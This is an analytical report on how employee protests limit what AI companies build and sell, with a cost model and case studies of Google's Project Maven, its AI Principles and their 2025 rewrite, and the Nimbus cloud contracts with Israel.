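# Staff objections as a limit on what AI companies build and sell, and how companies defuse them

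## How staff objections can limit an AI company, and how they can be defused

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computers to recognise objects in images, and Google did not renew the contract. In April 2026 Google employees made a similar protest against a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, but Google went ahead with the contract.

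The people who design and train large AI models are few, expensive and hard to replace, and many have views about who should use what they build. Some object to a customer, such as an army or a border agency. Others object to a use, such as mass surveillance, or think their employer is building something too dangerous. Since 2018 they have signed petitions, refused assignments, talked to reporters and resigned. Companies have occasionally dropped a customer in response. They have also kept the customer and offered staff published principles, a review board, a contract clause or a technical filter instead. Such an offer may make the feared use less likely, or it may do little except calm the people who complained, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

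### What an objection costs a company

A petition by itself does a company almost no harm, but the company has to fear what the signatories, or the people watching them, may do next.

Staff who object may leave. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argued that activism succeeded in the 2010s largely because AI researchers were scarce. Employers wanted more of them than there were and could not operate with only a few. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advised researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet", because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield expected this advantage to shrink if universities trained more specialists than companies wanted, or if the work shifted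 from research to routine implementation.

Staff who object may stay but not do the work. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected accounts from 115 software engineers with ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer, whose employer wanted a way round spam filters, deliberately built a tool that worked poorly. Another "pretended to complete the task but didn't". Some asked for a different project, which large employers can usually arrange while the first project continues. The company may never find out that work was done badly or not at all, so the cost is hard to estimate.

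Staff who object may talk to the press. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched US newspapers for protests by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025 and counted 153 actions. Thirty-three were anonymous leaks or whistleblowing to the press, and another 33 were petitions and other quiet internal protests. Publicity hurts some companies more than others. Google needs the public to keep using its services, as Belfield points out, while Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, depends on a smaller number of large clients.

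Finally, a staff revolt may make the customer lose confidence in the supplier. An army that builds its operations on a company's model wants to know that the company will still supply it next year. Abdalla reports that companies have since signed contracts with clauses that rule out cancellation under pressure from workers, which suggests that at least one party feared such a cancellation.

### Exit, voice and decoupling

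The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave (exit) or try to "change, rather than escape from" the state of affairs (voice). Resignations are exit, while petitions, complaints to a manager and leaks are voice. Refusing an assignment falls somewhere between. Management listens to a complaint partly because the person complaining could leave, but someone who has left can no longer complain from inside the organisation. One of the engineers who answered Widder and colleagues refused a project, saw the company hire someone else, and concluded that he would have done better to take the contract and do it badly.

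Sociologists call the company's response decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because the people whose approval they need expect to see them, and then keep those policies from affecting daily work. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where companies' published principles agree closely with one another but practice often lags behind them. Soon after companies began AI ethics initiatives, critics started calling them "ethics washing" or "ethics theater" (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

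Policy and practice can decouple without bad faith, because of a deadline, a badly defined job, or a responsibility shared among so many teams that nobody holds it. Written principles can also make a difference. Smith and colleagues surveyed 303 people in product management, the job of deciding what a product team builds and when, and found some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles. Respondents were reporting their own behaviour, so the size of the effect should be treated with caution. According to the research that Smith and colleagues review, bringing policy and practice back together usually takes either commitment from senior management or outside pressure, such as regulation, audits or public scrutiny. Staff are an unusual source of pressure because they work inside the company and can sometimes see whether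 a policy is followed.

### A model of the company's decision

Under a simple rule that combines the four costs, the company drops a deal when C, the expected cost of the objections to it, is greater than V, the deal's value to the company. C is the sum of the losses that each possible event (a departure, a leak, a lost customer) would bring, each multiplied by the event's probability.

Suppose a measure to calm the objectors costs p and lowers the expected cost of objections from C to C′. If the company would go ahead anyway, the measure pays for itself when C − C′ is greater than p. If C is greater than V, the company would otherwise abandon the deal, so the measure is worthwhile only when C′ + p is less than V. Neither condition includes the probability that the technology will do harm, which affects the decision only through what staff think about it.

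In a hypothetical example, a company stands to make $100 million from a contract, and 600 employees sign a letter against it. Management expects 12 of them to leave, at $2 million each in recruitment and lost time, for a total of $24 million. It allows $6 million for slower work, $10 million for bad publicity, and $5 million for a 5 per cent chance of losing other business worth $100 million. The total cost, C, is $45 million, so the company signs the contract. It would have turned the contract down if it had expected at least 40 departures, or one signatory in fifteen, with the other costs unchanged.

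Apart from the letter, the company also risks losing the scientist who leads the work on its next model and whom nobody else can replace. If she left, the model would be half a year late, at a cost of $1.5 billion. She has signed nothing, but her manager estimates a one in ten chance that she will leave over the contract. The expected cost is $150 million, more than the whole contract is worth. The company can give up the contract or try to make her less likely to leave.

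| Invented figures, in $ million | Chance that she leaves | Expected cost of losing her | Price of the measure | What is left of the contract's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10% | 150 | 0 | −50 |
| A review board that she trusts | 2% | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| A technical block on the use she fears | 1% | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| The same review board, once she has learned that it has no power | 8% | 120 | 5 | −25 |

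On these figures, the company chooses the board over the block because it is left with $65 million instead of $45 million, even though only the block prevents anything. If the scientist can find out how the board works, the board no longer saves the contract, and the block becomes the only option better than walking away. The company's choice therefore depends a good deal on what the objector can check, which is much less when the contract is for secret work.

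The model omits several factors. Executives have convictions of their own, and a harm can lead to lawsuits whether or not any employee foresaw it. Some staff want the contract and would resent losing it. A government may punish a supplier that withdraws. The cases of the letter and the scientist also overlap, because she may learn from the 600 signatures that her doubts are common. Nobody knows the probabilities, so the manager has to guess, and an employee who wants to stop a deal has a reason to exaggerate how likely she is to leave.

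### Reassuring and risk-reducing measures

In this section, a reassuring measure is a safeguard, rule or review whose main effect is to get staff to accept a decision, whatever it does to the risk. A risk-reducing measure is a safeguard that makes the feared use or harm less likely, whether or not staff know about it. One measure can do both, as the technical block does in the example.

In one case from the interviews by Widder and colleagues, an engineer's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking outside the work site, which would have protected the workers and satisfied him. His manager shared the worry but rejected the idea as too much work. The engineer resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project he had worked on. He thought that a resignation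 can give a client "cold feet". If he was right, the company lost the contract because it wouldn't do the extra work.

Another interviewee, a machine-learning researcher, feared that software for identifying faces would end up in surveillance. He argued to management largely that the team lacked the resources, and steered the project towards checking whether two pictures show the same person. The change reduced a risk, and would have done so even if no colleague had shared his worry. By contrast, one survey respondent mentioned a company policy that let staff decline to work on military software. Such a policy comforts those who object, but the military projects continue with other people unless the work needs the ones who decline.

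### What AI specialists say they object to, and what they say they would do

Two surveys of AI specialists from before the release of ChatGPT covered these questions. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in the autumn of 2019 to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least some questions. Opposition depended heavily on the use. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. Fifty-nine per cent supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and 9 per cent opposed it.

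The researchers then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. Most said they would avoid the project, take their concern to a superior and sign a petition. Of those who opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 42 per cent (31 per cent of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out to the media or online.

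The second survey found a calmer mood. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, wrote to about 4,000 employees with AI skills at US companies in the spring of 2020 and received 160 replies (4 per cent). Thirty-eight per cent felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon money, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and under a quarter were negative. Only 7 per cent felt extremely negative, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey. They also described one of several imaginary contracts to each respondent. Of those shown a contract for predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent of those shown one for augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers. The gap is informative, but the exact percentages are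 not reliable because the two groups had only 21 and 19 people in them.

The surveys' results differ partly because they reached different people. Zhang and colleagues sampled conference authors in many countries, and academics were more likely than others to reply. Aiken and colleagues sampled company staff in six American cities. The questions also differed, with one survey asking about a headset and the other about a weapon that picks its own targets. In both surveys, the purpose of the work mattered a great deal. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work was the most common personal reason against taking it on.

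People who object to how their work might be used may accept a promise about its use, which a company or its customer can offer. Just over 40 per cent of respondents told Aiken and colleagues that firmer Pentagon commitments on safety or privacy would make them more willing to do Pentagon work. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but two-thirds of the respondents had never heard of them. After the survey offered a link to the text, over half of the 72 who answered said that it made no difference to them. Nearly all the others said that they were now more willing, although they could not tell from the text whether the principles would change any project.

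More people say they would quit than actually do. The 31 per cent in the first survey includes people who would only threaten to quit, and respondents could say they would resign without giving up a salary. In the second survey, which asked about a specific contract, resigning was among the least popular choices. Of the thousands who signed the Maven letter, only "several" resigned in protest, according to Aiken and colleagues. That comparison is a little unfair, because Google ended the contract and so removed the reason to leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought harmful to society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. The threat is therefore real, and stronger among AI specialists than among technology workers in general, but a manager who took the 31 per cent as a forecast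 would set C far too high.

A newer survey covers developers in general. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at the company where they still worked.

### Which concerns engineers can act on

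Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their counts don't measure how common such concerns are. Military uses came up most often (17 mentions), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Their more useful finding is that concerns differ in how much of the organisation's purpose they call into question, from a bug, to a feature, to a whole product, to the reason the organisation exists.

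Employers respond well to small concerns that fit their interests. An engineer who noticed something wrong in a safety simulation for construction cranes set off a large investigation, which traced the fault to a data-entry error, and everyone was glad of it. By contrast, an engineer at a payday lender felt he could say nothing, because objecting to the business amounted to asking the founders to close it. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said. Objections to a military customer, or to building very powerful AI at all, are of this second kind, because a code change cannot settle them and the company can satisfy them only by giving up revenue or its purpose.

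Personal circumstances matter as well. Respondents with savings or without dependants found it easier to refuse. Those on work visas could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. Some found a friendly boss harder to confront than a distant one. A few had leverage. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to discipline or dismiss him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. One interviewee thought collective ultimatums work better, since management might decide it could not risk losing "a big chunk of employees".

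### How protest grew, and how companies adapted

Protest by technology professionals is older than the AI industry. Computer People for Peace demonstrated against the Vietnam War at computing conferences (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Tech Labor*). But such protest has grown steeply in recent years. Collective Action in Tech, a group that tracks these events, recorded one workplace action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021 (Anway, *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power*). In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied 150 documented collective actions.

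Most of this activism has little to do with who buys AI. In Abdalla's count for Google and Microsoft, 43 of the 153 actions concerned pay, benefits and employment status, and 22 concerned Palestine or opposition to war. But Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that activism over social causes made labour activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later. They attribute this to the solidarity a campaign builds among the employees who join it and the conflict it creates between them and management. A company that weighs an unpopular contract may therefore also face a pay dispute or a union drive a year later, which would be easy to leave out of C.

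Staff protest at Google and Microsoft seems to have peaked. Abdalla finds that reported actions were most common in the late 2010s and declined after 2020, with successes becoming rarer. He concedes that newspapers may simply have lost interest in covering them. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) sees signs in non-academic sources that large AI companies do more military work than before and meet less resistance from staff. Success was never the norm, even in 2018, the year of the Maven letter. That year, Microsoft employees called on the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft kept its bid and, according to Aiken and colleagues, won the contract in October 2019.

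Companies have also learned to counter objections. Sum and colleagues describe firings and other retaliation as increasingly common, and note that foreign staff on H-1B visas find it especially hard to speak out because their immigration status depends on their employer. In the model, retaliation lowers C by making each form of voice riskier for staff to use. The clauses against cancellation that Abdalla reports raise the threshold that C must pass. If walking away carries a penalty, the company drops the deal only when C exceeds V plus the penalty. Both tactics work well against a letter with 600 names but much less well against a scientist whom nobody can replace, because dismissing her would hurt the company as much as her resignation would, and no clause in a customer's contract obliges her to stay.

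## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2025

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would first mark objects in the footage, such as vehicles, buildings and people, in as many as 38 categories, and analysts would then check the results. The software could also follow individuals as they came and went, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron. Their article, published on the technology site Gizmodo on 6 March 2018, made Google's part in the project public.

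Maven's software was poor at first. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. On her account, special operations troops in Somalia received the software at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helped, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

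Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia. The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported that Google had used this intermediary to conceal its role. Many employees learned of the work only in late February 2018. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to colleagues quoted in an article that the AI Now Institute reposted. The news then spread on an internal mailing list and reached reporters within about a week.

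### "Non-offensive uses only"

Google first responded through a spokesperson, who said the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only" and that the company was working on "policies and safeguards". The spokesperson also described the project as a pilot in which Google provided access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for work on unclassified data.

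Google's statement that the uses were "non-offensive" was true in a narrow sense, since the software didn't fire weapons and a person looked at each image. But The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) pointed out the same day that the Pentagon had already announced that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State. The digital-rights group EFF also understood from the public record that the systems would flag people or objects for review, and that a missile strike would follow in some cases. Google named no means of holding the Pentagon to "non-offensive" uses, so the phrase offered reassurance but no protection, and few people were reassured.

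The point about free software was more awkward for the protesters because, as Gizmodo noted, if Google supplied only a toolkit that anyone can download, the military could keep using it after Google left. But Google seems to have supplied more than that. EFF took the wording of the staff letter to imply that Google had also provided expertise and engineers. Kraus writes that Google's own algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended.

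### The letter and the resignations

The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Reports of how many people signed it differ mainly because the number kept growing. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, counted more than 3,100 names on 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. In May Gizmodo put the figure at nearly 4,000. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) is also dated 4 April, but the Centre probably updated the headline later. Even 4,000 was less than 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

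The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could do as it liked with it.

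Greene defended the project at a staff meeting, and Google held several sessions at which supporters and opponents debated it. One employee told Gizmodo that management had promised news of an ethics policy within a few weeks, but nothing had appeared by mid-May. By then about a dozen employees were resigning, which Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to AI in drone warfare. Others were angrier about how executives had handled the complaints, and thought management no longer listened. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, later reported that senior AI researchers were among those who quit. Those who resigned were few compared with the 4,000 signatories, but they were the kind of employees Google would find hardest to replace.

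### What Google conceded

Google had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, but on 31 May The Intercept published leaked emails showing that the company's business development team expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The next morning Greene told the cloud division that there would be "no follow-on" when the contract ended, according to people at the meeting. The Washington Times (2018) quotes her as saying, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract". According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she also admitted that the backlash had hurt the company and said that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work.

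The staff had therefore won less than they had asked for. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months, until the contract ran out in March 2019, and it did not rule out other military contracts, including ones for AI.

In terms of the cost model, management gave up a potentially lucrative deal because the expected cost of keeping it was even larger. The loss was small for Google, since even the hoped-for $250 million a year would have been less than 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. An equally large protest might fail against a contract that mattered more to the company.

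### Who took over the work

In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that an unnamed technology company was taking over the work from Google's engineers but would use Google Cloud for some of it. He stressed that the company would rent basic computing power, not Google's AI services. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reports that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

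The Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, according to Kraus, and had another company maintain them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The company was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up that worked on Maven until Apple bought it, according to GeekWire, which cites a report in The Information. That report, Wingfield and Gold's *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*, explains that Apple had shown less interest in military business than its rivals. If the company was Xnor.ai, the algorithms stayed in use for most of another year after Google left, until Apple's takeover ended their use.

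Larger suppliers also took on Maven-related work. Microsoft started $30 million of it in 2019 and Amazon $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics, which cites contracts found by Jack Poulson, a researcher who had resigned from Google. Poulson's research group, Tech Inquiry, reports that ECS Federal, Google's former intermediary, received three of the four Maven contracts that the Pentagon's inspector general listed for September 2018 to February 2020.

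Palantir gained the most from Google's exit. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) described it as filling the void Google had left, which is only roughly right. Google had worked on recognising objects, while Palantir built the platform that shows soldiers those detections alongside maps and other intelligence. Palantir had begun that work in 2018, before Google left. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business seemed to be winding down. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* reports that Palantir's Maven contract of September 2020 was worth $91.2 million. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used the platform to help strike more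 than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

The protest mostly moved the work to other companies, though it may also have slowed it. In 2021 a US drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. Afterward, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance. He had a reason to exaggerate, and nobody can check whether Maven would have saved them. But Google's exit plausibly delayed the project, and Kraus also calls the episode a major setback. Still, Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest.

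### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, so they cannot be the reason that it gave up Maven. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven were general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The part that answered the protest was a list of four applications that the company would not pursue:

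- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised rules of international law and human rights

The list is narrower than it looks. The entry on overall harm let Google proceed despite a material risk if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The entry on surveillance depends on norms that Google did not identify. It is doubtful whether the entry on weapons would have covered Maven. Google had always maintained that the software was meant to sort images for human review, which would mean that its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. A critic could reply that finding a target directly facilitates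 a strike, but Google would have decided whether to accept that argument.

The signatories had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google promised to continue military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would judge uses partly by whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom ones. This distinction explains how the ethics review could approve Maven's next supplier as a cloud customer in 2019.

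Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons welcomed the pledge. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), written for the Arms Control Association, combines this welcome with doubt about whether the principles could hold Google to account or keep it out of similar programmes.

### JEDI and other tests of the principles

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes a Google spokesperson giving two reasons: the company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract required government certifications that Google lacked.

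The reason about principles makes sense for a cloud contract, because a supplier that runs a customer's computing for a decade has little idea in advance what the customer will run. But the certification requirements alone would have been a serious obstacle, and Tech Inquiry argues that Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win, so Google withdrew mainly to avoid an embarrassing loss. Google's other statements fit that reading fairly well. Google said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. Edwards (2018) reports that Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to more than one cloud supplier.

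The Pentagon abandoned JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a contract that several suppliers could share. That November, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reported that Google was pursuing the new contract. In December 2022 Google won a place on it alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The AI Principles, the customer and the broad purpose had not changed, but this time Google had a realistic chance of winning. In Google's defence, a supplier on a shared contract can decline particular orders, which a sole supplier can hardly do.

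There is little other evidence of what the principles prevented. Google took a cybersecurity contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, which the principles clearly allowed. It did not bid for a data-analysis tool for US immigration enforcement, but it didn't tell Data Center Dynamics that the principles were the reason. When The Intercept reported that the border agency had accepted a proposal to use Google Cloud for AI work, including on a "virtual" border wall, the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, cited the agency's assurance that it was not testing Google's products for immigration enforcement at the southern border.

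Google may have turned down other projects in private, and an effective ethics review would leave few public traces. But the known case that should have tested Google's review went badly. In August 2018, two months after Google published its AI principles, staff learned from the press about Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Google could argue that a search engine was not the sort of AI application the principles addressed, though their ban on technology that contravenes human rights would seem to apply to censorship. Two employees wrote anonymously, in an email that Belfield quotes, that staff protest against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". Google later dropped Dragonfly, after another open letter and much outside criticism.

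### The ethics council and the internal forums

In late March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a project. Staff objected almost immediately to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, just over a week after announcing it.

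Fortune (2019) counts the council's end among the times when management did exactly what its workers wanted. But the victory also left staff without the only outside review on offer, though a weak one, and the company without a body meant to reassure people. Since the council never met, we can't know whether its advice would have made any difference.

The previous autumn, staff had shown how quickly they could organise. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes the walkout of 1 November 2018 over sexual harassment. It began with 100 people in Tokyo, within thirteen hours had filled the lifts at Google's New York offices, and drew about 20,000 people worldwide. Google itself had set up much of what staff used to organise, including mailing lists, message boards and a weekly meeting where anyone could question the executives.

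In 2019 management began to restrict internal discussion. New guidelines in August told employees not to disrupt the working day with heated political arguments, and Google announced moderators and a tool for reporting posts. In November Pichai cut the weekly meeting to once a month and limited it to products and strategy. He said that few people still attended and that some were leaking what they heard. Google had a reasonable case, since the arguments had become bitter and some staff found them hostile. But Maven became a scandal because an engineer could write a post that thousands of colleagues could read. Rules that discourage such posts make staff less likely to hear about the next contract in time to object, without making the contract safer.

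### The Pentagon's own principles

The Pentagon had also drawn conclusions from Maven. The project depended on outside companies from the start, and its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, had told an industry audience in 2017 that the only way to build such systems was "with commercial partners alongside us". In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that staff can audit how a system was built, and "governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, had drafted the principles.

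Officials were open about the principles' value for recruiting. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven and by then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Associated Press that the principles were helping to regain support in the technology industry, where people had wanted such a discussion. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman also told the AP that she feared ethics washing, because the Pentagon required "appropriate" human judgment and that word can mean almost anything.

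The principles were arguably real policy. The Pentagon's technology-buying office turned them into guidelines for contractors in 2021, and in January 2023 the department wrote them into its directive on autonomous weapons, which binds the people who develop and approve such systems. An army also has its own reasons to want software that works and can be turned off, regardless of what engineers think.

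The argument that the principles were outreach rests partly on how little outsiders can check. Maven's budget is secret, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google controversy. Manson heard discouraging accounts from insiders. One officer described approving the software's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An influential member of the team often said that people who can't build AI talk about AI ethics, though he says he meant only that he feared badly performing AI more than unethical AI. The principles had limited success as outreach, since most of the AI specialists in the Georgetown survey had never heard of them.

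The Pentagon and the protesters also had different concerns. In 2017 Schmidt had said the technology community feared that the military would use its work "to kill people incorrectly". Reliable and governable software addresses that fear and may well reduce the risk of mistakes. But the Google letter had objected to helping with the killing at all, and the Pentagon's principles did not address that objection because they forbid no particular use.

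The Pentagon's relations with Google's management recovered much sooner than its relations with Google's staff. Google hired Josh Marcuse from the Defense Innovation Board in 2020, but some Pentagon officials were still wary of the company years later.

### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with a shorter text that lists no forbidden applications. The four bans were still on its website on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). A spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

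Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the explanation in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argue that AI has become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now publish their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. They write that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". This is a serious argument for working with a democratic army, but it explains less well why Google also needed to drop its promise about surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis later maintained that the principles had not changed.

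Google still says that its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will consider whether a customer wants custom development or a widely available product. In 2018, only one of its bans had an exception for cases where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google now applies that test to everything, so it could approve a weapon if it trusted the customer enough.

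Human Rights Watch (2025) took Google's rewrite of its guidelines as proof that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, since the company could abandon them at will. It conceded that it was unclear how far Google had ever followed them, but noted that workers had been able to cite them when they pushed back against a project. It was easier for an engineer to argue that a contract breached company policy than to argue that it was wrong, and the rewrite made the policy argument much harder to use against weapons and surveillance work.

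## Google's and Microsoft's cloud contracts with Israel

In April 2021, while Google's original AI Principles were still in force, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Microsoft lost the bid but kept selling similar services to Israel's Ministry of Defense under its ordinary commercial terms. Employees of both Google and Microsoft protested, especially after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, and both companies fired some of them. Google still has its contract. Microsoft shut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, seven weeks after journalists revealed what the unit was storing.

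### What Google and Amazon sold

Cloud customers rent storage, computing power and software from a supplier instead of buying their own machines. Nimbus was reportedly worth $1.2 billion to its two suppliers together, but Google hoped for more. According to confidential documents in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Google staff estimated in early 2021 that a purpose-built data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. They expected the money to come from the military, banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva.

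Google and Amazon both promised to build data centres in Israel. Israel wanted to keep government and security data away from foreign regulators, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Biddle (2024) reported in *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* that the customers include the Ministry of Defense and the army, and that Israel requires its main weapons makers to buy from the two companies.

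Google usually tells critics that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. This describes the contract's aim but doesn't specify what the customer may do under it. According to the documents, Google expected from the start that Nimbus would include unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and for Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. A second contract, code-named Natrolite, was to cover classified work. Google didn't respond when The Intercept asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. Its usual answer may therefore be accurate about Nimbus but leave out most of what the protesters wanted to know.

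### What Google could see and what it could stop

Before Google bid, its staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Google could not restrict which services or information the government moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for anything that did not break applicable law, which in practice meant Israeli law.

After Google had won, its staff wrote in a second document that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years and that Google had little ability to withdraw. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the government's reading would prevail. Google would also set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would join drills with the security services and receive information they could not share with the rest of the company.

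Google's staff recommended that the company seek further assurances against human rights violations, but it is unclear whether Israel gave them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine-learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. Google could hardly have followed that advice, because the contract barred it from restricting services. The Intercept had reported in 2022 that Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense, could use Google Cloud's full range of AI tools.

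Google publicly relies on its Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids customers from violating other people's legal rights. Its staff seem to have read the policy as a ban on things like sexual imagery and computer viruses. They rated the risk of a breach as fairly low because they believed a government would not post such content. When reporters asked a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry whether the suppliers could ever end the service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

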